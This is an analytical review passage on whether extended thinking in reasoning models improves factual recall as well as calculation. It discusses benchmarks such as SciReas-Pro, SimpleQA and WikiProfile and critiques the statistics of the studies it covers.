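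This fits the idea that a model can often retrieve a fact without writing anything, but usually needs to write out a calculation. The evidence is weak, though. In Qwen2.5-7B, the biomedical test was only slightly ahead of the logic test, so most of the contrast came from easy science questions. Another internal measure, the share of a model's activity that was close to zero, seemed to arrange the benchmarks in a smooth order. Most of that order disappeared when Wang and colleagues ended every prompt with the same word, and the measure didn't separate knowledge from reasoning benchmarks with or without this change.

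A further experiment shows that models may not reason when they answer questions labeled as requiring reasoning. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Across six models and two benchmarks, one of them mathematical, the median drop in accuracy was about 35 points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only about one point, so some of the original correct answers must have depended on seeing the right option in the list.

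### Questions that models solve only with more effort

Li and colleagues built the SciReas suite from ten science benchmarks, selecting sections by hand. Two authors sampled 20 questions from each candidate section and kept the section only if all 20 required both outside knowledge and several steps. A third author repeated the check and agreed on 90.1% of the sections. They kept 75 of the 111 sections and sampled questions from the largest ones to reduce their size, which left 15,567 questions in the suite.

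Some of those questions, like the one about molecular symmetry, still depended mostly on recall. To find the harder ones, Li and colleagues ran o3-mini and o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort and kept every question that at least one model got wrong at low effort but right at high effort. This set, SciReas-Pro, has 1,260 questions, about 8% of the suite.

The difference between low and high effort is much larger on SciReas-Pro than on the full suite. It grows from 3.0 to 12.2 points for GPT-5 and from 0.35 to 2.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues chose the SciReas-Pro questions because extra thinking had helped on them, so the larger difference doesn't prove that extra thinking helps most on reasoning-heavy questions. A question would also be included if more thinking had helped o3-mini recall an obscure fact.

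Chance also affects which questions are selected. Models' answers vary between attempts, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a question at either effort level has a 25% chance of failing at low effort and succeeding at high effort. The question would then be selected even though effort made no difference. This would exaggerate the gap for o3-mini and o4-mini if Li and colleagues measured it with the same answers they used to select the questions. It can't explain the wider gap for GPT-5, which wasn't used in the selection. GPT-5's result shows that more effort tends to help different models on the same questions, but not whether this is because those questions need reasoning.

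Difficulty could also explain part of the wider gap. The selection removes questions that the two small models always or never solved, so a larger share of the remaining questions are of intermediate difficulty. If extra effort raised a model's log-odds of answering correctly by 0.5 on every question, its accuracy would rise by 12.2 points on questions it had solved half the time, but by only 1.9 points on questions it had solved 95% of the time. A set with more questions of intermediate difficulty would therefore show a wider gap even if effort helped equally with every kind of question.

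In one of several checks, Li and colleagues repeated the selection with Qwen3-32B, keeping the 3,208 questions it solved only with thinking on. The effort gap grew from 2.2 to 4.4 points for o3 and from 1.8 to 7.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. So the result doesn't depend on using OpenAI's models as selectors, but this check has the same circularity because it also selects questions by model behaviour.

They also compared the questions where effort made a difference for o3-mini with those where it did for o4-mini, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Agreement ranged from 72% to 94%, depending on the benchmark. These figures appear to include questions where effort made no difference for either model, since agreement is highest on benchmarks where effort changed few answers. If so, the agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because picking 8% of the questions at random for each of two models would produce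 about 85% agreement.

The two human checks are more useful because they don't rely on the effort gap. In the first, judges saw a SciReas-Pro question beside another SciReas question and chose which one they thought needed more reasoning. GPT-4.1 chose the SciReas-Pro question 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and Li and colleagues report 78% agreement for human annotators. In the second, judges saw a model's wrong low-effort answer and its correct high-effort answer, and decided why the low-effort answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 attributed the error to insufficient reasoning in 91% of cases, and human annotators did so in 90%. If the model had recalled a necessary fact only at high effort, the judges should have attributed the error to missing knowledge, so these results are some evidence that such cases are uncommon.

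The annotators were the paper's own authors, however, and they judged only 80 cases in each check. The instructions for the first check also listed advanced mathematical computation as a sign that a question needs reasoning, so an annotator who followed them would tend to choose the more mathematical question.

### How much of the effect is mathematics

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found that step-by-step prompting added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics, 6.9 on logic and 0.7 on other tasks. In their own tests on MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions in which the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. These results are for prompting and predate most reasoning models.

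Li and colleagues also found that raising the effort setting of reasoning models improved accuracy more on SciReas questions with mathematics than on those without. They counted a question as having mathematics if it contained a number that wasn't part of a word or a formula such as H2O, which gave 8,527 questions with mathematics and 4,757 without.

By the same rule, 1,172 of the 1,260 questions in SciReas-Pro (93%) contain mathematics, compared with 64% of the SciReas questions that Li and colleagues sorted. But the rule is loose enough that it would count the question about the mechanic as mathematical because it gives a temperature and a pulse, although answering it takes no calculation. So fewer than 93% of the questions may need mathematics, but SciReas-Pro is clearly weighted towards it.

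Only 88 questions in SciReas-Pro have no mathematics, too few for firm conclusions. Li and colleagues trained two small conventional models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and both improved on the mathematical questions, from 14.3% to 17.6% and from 11.5% to 17.2%. On the 88 questions without mathematics, one model answered one more question correctly and the other did not improve. When the training also included worked solutions from science and engineering, the models answered 13 and 9 more of the 88 questions correctly than with mathematics alone. Those solutions contain scientific facts as well as reasoning, so the improvement could come from either. Li and colleagues also ran experiments that supply the facts directly, which are needed to separate the two effects.

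The results for the ten benchmarks in SciReas are less clear-cut. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, from low to high reasoning effort. The last column averages the changes for o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

| Benchmark, as used in SciReas | Main content | o3-mini | GPT-5 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | Competition mathematics and physics | +11.6 | +4.8 | +6.1 |
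| SuperGPQA | Graduate science and engineering | +13.5 | +3.8 | +5.9 |
| SciBench | College-level problem-solving | +20.3 | +1.6 | +4.9 |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | +10.5 | +3.1 | +4.7 |
| LAB-Bench | Practical biology | +2.3 | +7.8 | +4.0 |
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate physics | +4.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Mixed science and mathematics | +2.9 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| SciKnowEval | Applied scientific knowledge | +2.9 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
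| SciRIFF | Questions about research papers | +0.5 | +3.3 | +0.7 |
| SciEval | Applied knowledge and calculation | −0.4 | −1.3 | −0.8 |

o3-mini improved roughly as the mathematical explanation predicts, gaining most on SciBench and little on practical biology and research papers. GPT-5 gained most on LAB-Bench and little on SciBench. One reason may be that SciBench has a practical ceiling, since all six models scored between 66% and 72% on it at high effort. SciEval and MMLU-Pro also left little room for improvement, because most scores were already above 80% at low effort.

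The results therefore depend heavily on how questions are sorted. Studies that label whole benchmarks support the usual account, but eight of the 20 scores that Wang and colleagues averaged for reasoning come from mathematics tests. Selecting questions by behaviour is circular and yields mostly mathematical questions. The medical classifier offers the best test of reasoning without much calculation, and its results are mixed. The comparison of o4-mini with GPT-4o fits the usual account, and so do the results of imitation training when compared with step-by-step prompting. However, step-by-step prompting itself helped Llama more with knowledge than with reasoning.

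The questions these studies call "reasoning-heavy" are often mathematical, but not always. LAB-Bench contains little conventional mathematics, yet higher reasoning effort helped all six models on it. Many of its questions involve cloning or genetic sequences and require the solver to track strings of letters exactly. This is closer to the symbolic tasks that Sprague and colleagues describe than to clinical judgement. The SciRIFF questions, which include deciding whether a paper's evidence supports a claim, require inference but depend less on manipulating symbols exactly. Higher effort helped much less on SciRIFF, and made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse.

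## Experiments that switch thinking on and off for factual questions

Step-by-step prompting helped Llama 3.1 8B more with knowledge than with reasoning, but this finding came from one small conventional model, and some of the "knowledge-heavy" questions probably needed inference. A more direct test is to ask a reasoning model for single facts with thinking off and then on.

Testing one model with thinking on and off avoids the differences in training data that complicate comparisons such as GPT-4o with o1. Both modes use the same parameters and therefore the same stored knowledge, so if the model gets a fact right only with thinking on, additional stored knowledge can't be the reason.

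Switching thinking on and off isolates the effect of thinking but not of reasoning training, which the model has had in both modes. Developers may also have put less work into the mode without thinking, which would make thinking look more useful than it is. A model can also keep reasoning in its answers when thinking is off, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of thinking. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out inferences in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions when thinking was disabled. Their questions came from general benchmarks, and they found that models more easily give an answer without reasoning when a question has a fact-like format.

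### Recall over 100 attempts

Gekhman and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on two closed-book sets of 1,000 questions each. One was SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA. The other came from four EntityQuestions templates, for questions about a product's maker, an artist's music label, a work's author and a person's spouse. Guessing rarely works on these template questions because they have so many possible answers.

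Each model answered every question up to 100 times in each mode, which let them estimate pass@k for every k from 1 to 100. If *c* of *n* sampled answers to a question are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. For a question with 2 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. Pass@k with a large *k* therefore shows whether the model can produce the right answer, even if only rarely.

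Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, often by more at high *k*. The most striking case was Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, where pass@k nearly doubled. By contrast, studies of mathematics and programming that compare a reasoning model with the model it was trained from usually find gains at low *k* that fade at high *k*, which suggests that training mostly made answers the original model could already reach more likely.

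Different sampling settings may explain part of the near-doubling. Following Alibaba's recommendations, Gekhman and colleagues let Qwen3-32B choose among the most likely tokens making up 95% of the probability when thinking was on, but only 80% when it was off. The tighter limit excludes unlikely answers, which matter most at high *k*. The temperature was slightly higher with thinking off, which has the opposite effect because it makes answers more varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved with thinking on, and its settings were identical in both modes, so the settings can't explain the whole result.

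Weaker models seemed to benefit more from thinking, but the gains were measured in relative terms. Gekhman and colleagues averaged the percentage improvement in pass@k over all values of *k*, giving more weight to higher values of *k*. A rise from 10% to 20% therefore counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%, so a model that starts low can more easily show a large gain.

Thinking improved recall on SimpleQA-Verified even though 903 of its 1,000 questions involve only a single step, which is evidence against the idea that thinking helps by breaking questions into parts. If it did, the questions labeled as taking several steps or requiring reasoning should have gained the most, but they gained no more than the simple ones. This second result is weaker evidence, because there were few such questions and the confidence intervals were wide and overlapping, so a real difference could have been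 missed.

### Meaningless text in place of thinking

One possible explanation is that thinking gives the model more computation. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does more if it writes a long passage before the answer, whatever its content. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model then answered as if it had written this text itself.

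The filler raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The model could have improved just because it was in thinking mode, perhaps because it had more training in that mode. To check, the researchers ran it in thinking mode with "Let me think." written only once, so that only the length of the filler differed. The full-length filler did consistently better.

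For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered 2019 with thinking off and correctly answered 2018 with thinking on. In its thinking, it only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't run. It also answered correctly after the full-length filler, but not after the single sentence. More filler helped only up to a point, and results on SimpleQA-Verified got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens.

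With its ordinary thinking, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, though these figures exclude a few questions. So on a single attempt, filler alone gave roughly three-quarters of the benefit of thinking on the first set and nearly nine-tenths on the second. These shares are surprisingly large, since Gekhman and colleagues credit the content of the thinking with most of the benefit, but they base that conclusion on the whole pass@k curve rather than on single attempts.

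### Related facts

Gekhman and colleagues read the model's thinking and found few derivations. It consisted mostly of candidate answers, plans for searches and recalled facts related to the question. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect "factual priming". Psychologists have described something similar in people, who recall a concept more easily after thinking of a related one.

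To test whether the facts themselves helped, they used the following procedure:

1. Extract every complete factual statement from the model's thinking.
2. Remove statements that only repeat the question.
3. Remove statements that give away the correct answer, or the answer the model had settled on.
4. Ask the question again with only the remaining facts, either in the prompt with thinking off or in place of the model's own thinking.
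5. Repeat step 4 with meaningless text of about the same length.

The facts did much better than the meaningless text in both versions. Even with thinking off, a short list of facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with a much shorter list of facts worked as well as the full thinking.

Step 3 may be flawed because it kept statements that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, so the model might have picked a likely name from the list without recalling anything. Removing every fact that mentioned the answer reduced the benefit, but it was still well above that of meaningless text. Leaked answers may therefore explain some of the original gain, but not all of it.

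In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write out linking facts and pass them to a second model, which received no training. With Qwen3-8B, the second model's accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, rose from 36.2% to 42.3%. The rest of its input stayed the same, so the added facts must have caused the gain. But both models also received some retrieved information, and the first may have learned some of the facts during training, so this is only indirect evidence about closed-book recall.

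### The risk of invented facts

The facts a model recalls while thinking can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each fact in the sampled thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. The gap was wider on EntityQuestions (71.1% versus 32.2%).

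Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, so answers with false facts would be less accurate even if the false facts did no harm. They therefore compared samples with and without false facts for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them and fitted a line, whose slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

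This evidence is weaker than it looks, because accuracy estimated from as few as ten samples is noisy, and noise in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. A bad attempt may also produce both the false fact and the wrong answer, without one causing the other. Still, false facts can presumably mislead a model if true facts can help it.

Keeping only the samples whose facts all passed the check would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The check relied on web search, so a closed-book model couldn't filter its samples this way.

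### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Thinking can only improve recall this much if models store many facts that they can't normally retrieve, and Calderon and colleagues measured how many. Their study isn't fully independent, since both papers came from Google Research and share two authors.

The WikiProfile benchmark has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band. Two questions give the model the preceding text from Wikipedia and ask it to supply the missing name. Four are closed-book, two asking for the bassist and two asking for the band. The other four are multiple-choice versions of the closed-book questions.

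Thirteen models answered each question eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off. For the conventional models, "on" meant a prompt to reason step by step. A fact counted as encoded if, with thinking off, the model was right more than half the time on at least one of the two questions that supplied the Wikipedia text. The fact counted as known if the model was right more than half the time on all four closed-book questions. These definitions give five knowledge profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each for two leading models of 2025 and for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller conventional model from Google.

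| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

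Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Even with thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%. Most of their wrong answers on the benchmark involved facts they had encoded but couldn't recall.

However, the definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A model needs to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as encoded, but all four others for it to count as known. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would appear to encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. Real results on the same fact are not independent, which makes the distortion smaller. The definitions don't account for the gain from thinking, though, because the standard for "known" is the same with thinking on or off.

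Among the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. For GPT-5, these made up 33.7% of all facts, and thinking recovered 64% of them (21.5 percentage points). Thinking recovered far fewer of the facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues report 5–15%, although one passage of their paper gives the upper end as 20%. The figures for unencoded facts are imprecise for the best models, since there were only about 40 such facts for Gemini 3 Pro.

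The contrast suggests that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts they have stored. Thinking may instead help them infer the answer from other facts. Inference would also work less well on facts a model hasn't stored, because the model may know little else about the subject. Calderon and colleagues consider retrieval the simpler explanation, because none of the facts should take several steps to work out.

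They also considered whether thinking just makes the answers more varied, which would raise pass@k by making it more likely that at least one is right. But for most of the models trained to think, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking also increased the number of questions they got right almost every time, which greater variety can't explain. With step-by-step prompts, three of the Gemma 3 models got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently. This may mean that reliable gains in recall require reasoning training, though the Gemma models also differ from the others in size and training data.

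### Rare facts and reversed questions

Popular facts were only slightly more likely to be encoded than rare ones, but much easier to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones.

Thinking added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude from this that thinking helps most where recall is weakest. But the popular facts gained more in log-odds (1.45 versus 1.07). Although thinking clearly recovered more rare facts, it may not have eased recall more for them than for popular facts.

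GPT-5 also recalled more encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text (82.9%) than when it reversed the order (74%). Thinking added 12 points on the direct questions and 19 on the reversed ones, which also gained slightly more in log-odds. On multiple-choice versions, the models did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, or better. They had evidently stored the link between the two names, since they could recognise the answer but had trouble producing it.

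### Tests by other researchers

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested the same models on recall, using trivia questions from TriviaQA, and on mathematics, using competition problems from MATH. They turned thinking off by forcing the model to leave its thinking section empty. The last column converts the scores.

| Model and test | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
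|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | 14.9 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH | 25.9% | 80.9% | 55.0 | 2.49 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, TriviaQA | 41.4% | 55.1% | 13.7 | 0.55 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, MATH | 71.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 | 0.87 |

Recall improved a lot, but mathematics improved more on both scales. The true difference is probably larger, because models with thinking off can still work through a mathematics problem in their answers. That would explain why a third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored about 65% on MATH in both modes. Its trivia score rose only from 11.8% to 12.7%, perhaps because such a small model has stored few facts.

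Reasoning training can also target recall directly. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-20b for correct trivia answers, which raised its TriviaQA score from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that wasn't used in the training, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. Some of the gain may come from facts in the training questions, but the result suggests that a model trained to reason on mathematics and code can still improve at recall. On SimpleQA, whose facts are more obscure, the score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

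Thinking helped less when tested across a wider range of models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking on about 1,300 questions, ranging from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Thinking raised scores in 18 of the 30 pairs, and the average gain was only 2.3 points. The changes ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

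Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies count refusals. Li scores "I don't know" as a failure, and attributes the losses largely to models declining to answer more often when thinking was on. Calderon and colleagues leave such answers out of their scores, so extra caution does little to lower a model's score. Their profiles also leave out facts that a model knew with thinking off but not with it on, which makes thinking look slightly better than it is. A user who needs an answer may care more about Li's measure, but it is less informative about whether thinking helps a model retrieve what it knows.

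In Li's test, thinking helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure ones. This fits the fact that thinking can't supply information the model never stored.

Thinking often helps models retrieve facts they have stored, so the claim that reasoning leaves recall unchanged is false in general. The gain is sometimes 15 points or more, but it varies widely and tends to be smaller than in mathematics. Thinking does little for facts a model hasn't stored, which is consistent with the low recall scores of small reasoning models such as gpt-oss-120b.

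When thinking helps a model solve a science problem, it may have helped the model recall a fact, reason, or both. *IsoSci* (2026) matches science problems that share a structure but draw on different knowledge. In its main comparison, 41 of 43 gains from thinking depended on domain knowledge.

### From Wikipedia to specialist science

Few of these questions resemble what a working biologist or chemist would ask. The EntityQuestions templates cover products, musicians, books and marriages. WikiProfile covers more subjects, but Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded so that they could test small models too. The 95–98% figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored nearly everything in the scientific literature.

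Even the "rare" facts in WikiProfile are about subjects with their own Wikipedia page. Wikipedia is prominent in most training data, and other sites repeat many of its facts. By contrast, the concentration of a reagent in one laboratory's protocol may appear in a single paper, or only in its supplementary files. Models may have stored far fewer facts of this kind, which would leave less for thinking to retrieve.

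Specialist tests give much lower scores. GPT-5 recalled 84% of the WikiProfile facts with thinking on but scored only 39% on AA-Omniscience. The comparison is rough because Jackson and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions for AA-Omniscience. If GPT-5 had stored many of the facts it missed, better thinking could raise its AA-Omniscience score considerably without new training data.

Much practical knowledge also doesn't fit the format, because Calderon and colleagues kept only questions with exactly one correct answer that doesn't change over time. For example, how long to incubate a culture may depend on the strain, temperature and equipment. Knowing which of these matters is part of the skill, and an experienced scientist may never have written it down.

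The method could be applied to specialist science, because Calderon and colleagues designed their process for generating questions so that others could use it on different texts, including those of a single field. They put the cost of profiling one leading model on WikiProfile at about $500.

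## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

On factual questions, a model that already thinks for a few hundred tokens mostly doesn't recall more when it thinks for several thousand. Comparing the model with thinking on and off can't show this, because that only tests whether it benefits from thinking at all.

### Closed-book questions at several thinking lengths

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of closed-book questions. The first two sets were 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which is meant to reflect what people commonly want to know. The third, FRAMES, has 824 questions that often require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

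To make the models think longer, the researchers raised the effort setting on five OpenAI models and Grok-3 mini, and the token budget on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For the other five, all small open-weight models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times.

Most models' accuracy barely changed as they thought longer. o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points when its thinking nearly tripled. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3–5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing between medium and high, although their thinking more than doubled again.

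The two Gemini models were the main exception. Their accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than six points as the budget increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens, probably because 256 tokens often weren't enough for them to finish thinking. Larger budgets brought no further gain. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out of budget while planning how to find a figure and answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it finished thinking and confidently gave a wrong figure.

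Most models had an instruction to answer only when sure, so longer thinking could have helped them recall more facts but also made them more cautious, leaving their accuracy flat. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the SimpleQA test on four models without that instruction. GPT-5 and o3-mini still scored about the same at every effort level, so caution doesn't explain their flat accuracy.

The experiment could easily have missed small gains. With 800 questions and an accuracy of 40%, the margin of error on a single score is about 3.4 points, so a gain like the two points Claude Fable 5.2 showed on AA-Omniscience between "high" and "max" would be hard to detect. The results for the five open-weight models are also less informative than the others, because forcing a model to continue after it tries to stop may not have the same effect as training it to use a longer budget.

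### Why wrong answers increase

Although accuracy barely changed, several models gave many more wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of all questions, unlike the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. Between low and high effort, this share rose on SimpleQA by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

Most of the questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong with more thinking but not with less were ones it had previously declined to answer. These made up 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA and more than 85% on the other two sets.

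The 95% figure is less striking than it seems, because a model that knows few of the answers has few correct answers to lose. If gpt-oss-20b had answered 5% of the questions correctly at low effort and declined 60%, declined questions would make up 92% of those it hadn't got wrong, and new errors spread at random over that group would produce nearly the same result. Arithmetic supports the explanation better. Every question ends up correct, wrong or unanswered, so if wrong answers rise by 25 percentage points while accuracy stays flat, the share of unanswered questions must fall by about 25 points.

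How good are the extra attempts? Zhao and colleagues report an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones:

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n},$$

where *c*, *i* and *n* are the shares of correct, incorrect and unanswered questions. At low effort, GPT-5 got 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions right and 14.9% wrong, so about 74% of its attempts succeeded. At high effort its wrong answers rose to about 24%, while its F-score stayed around 52%. Solving for *c* gives an accuracy of about 43.5%, or two points more than at low effort. GPT-5 therefore attempted roughly 11% more of the questions and got only about one in five of these right. This estimate is rough, because the F-score is rounded, but the extra attempts were clearly much worse than the original ones.

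Longer thinking can instead reduce wrong answers. Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points at high effort, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by over 12 points with longer thinking. But when these models avoided an earlier error, they usually declined to answer (93% of cases for Grok-3 mini and 89% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B) rather than finding the right answer. Whether wrong answers rose or fell, longer thinking mainly changed how willing the models were to answer.

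Zhao and colleagues tested repeated sampling by having five models answer each question up to 15 times and taking the most common response. Wrong answers fell for every model, but accuracy rarely improved much. The largest gain was four points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA. Most of the avoided errors again became "I don't know", except for Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric, where two-thirds became correct answers. Voting reduces wrong answers because wrong guesses tend to differ from one sample to the next.

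Zhao and colleagues suggest that long thinking makes models overconfident through something like confirmation bias. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details until it was "fairly sure". This resembles the harm from invented facts that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

The wider evidence for confirmation bias is weaker than the example. In gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers on SimpleQA, the final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the thinking at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. Zhao and colleagues describe this as earlier, but the thinking was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the answer probably first appeared about three times as many tokens from the start. They also find that wrong answers recur more often in longer thinking, but this could be true of correct answers too,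 since a longer text has more room for repetition.

### Gains from longer thinking in small models

*Follow the Path* (2025) seems to contradict these results. Its first version, titled *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality*, reported that larger token budgets and repeated sampling consistently improved accuracy on factual questions by 2–8%. The researchers tested six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of conventional models, after training them to imitate worked solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

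Differences in thinking budget explain much of the disagreement. The gains began from a budget of 256 tokens and levelled off at about 2,048. GPT-5, which determines its own stopping point, already averaged 477 thinking tokens on SimpleQA at its low setting, so the starting point of Zhao and colleagues' comparison already included much of the useful thinking. When they tested very small budgets with the Gemini models, they also found a gain of about six points.

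The questions differed too. *Follow the Path* used six sets of complex questions, many of which require following a chain of facts from one person or place to another. FRAMES is the most similar of Zhao and colleagues' sets, and two of their models gained 3–5 points on it. Most SimpleQA questions ask for one fact, so the model has less to work out after recalling it.

Model size and scoring probably explain some of the remaining difference in results. Imitation training raised the single-attempt accuracy of models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters by up to 10 points, but models with more than 3 billion benefited less. Zhao and colleagues tested only models with more than 3 billion parameters. Repeated sampling also looks more effective when one correct answer among several is enough, as in pass@k, than when the most common answer must be correct.

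The abstract of the published version, *Follow the Path* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2026), does not include the 2–8% claim. It instead reports that the trained models beat the originals by 6–14 points when at least one of 16 answers had to be correct. Both sets of models had the same number of attempts, so this result measures the effect of training on worked solutions that draw on a database of linked facts and provides little evidence about the effect of longer thinking.

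### The first few hundred tokens

Zhao and colleagues also compared thinking with no thinking, using the lowest thinking setting for each model. The table gives their SimpleQA results as percentages of all questions. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" is the "minimal" setting, at which the models wrote no thinking tokens.

| Model | Average thinking tokens | Correct, off | Correct, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on |
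|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 296 | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 469 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 |

GPT-5's accuracy more than doubled with its first 477 tokens of thinking, a gain of 21 points. Using about ten times as many tokens added only about two more points. The two lines of evidence are therefore compatible, because early thinking recovers facts that the model has stored but can't immediately recall, and further thinking recovers few others. *Thinking to Recall* found that short lists of related facts gave much of the benefit of full thinking, which fits this account.

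Some of the gains in the table may not be gains in recall. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 71% of the questions instead of 42%, but the share of its attempts that were correct rose only from 30% to 32%. Much of its improvement could therefore come from answering more often. GPT-5 mini is clearer evidence of better recall, because it got more questions right while attempting far fewer. The two Qwen models didn't recall more, but they became less likely to guess.

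On FRAMES, which needs more reasoning than SimpleQA, the first stretch of thinking helped five of the six models much more than it did on SimpleQA. GPT-5 rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, but it had declined to answer three-quarters of the questions when it did not think first, so the rise exaggerates the gain. Both Qwen models gained about nine points, despite gaining nothing on SimpleQA. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.4 points.

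Li and colleagues built SciReas-Pro by comparing low effort with high effort, so it reflects the effect of thinking longer rather than the effect of thinking at all. If low effort already recovers most of the facts a model can reach, this comparison will miss most of the effect of thinking on recall. That would help explain why annotators blamed poor reasoning for most of the low-effort errors.

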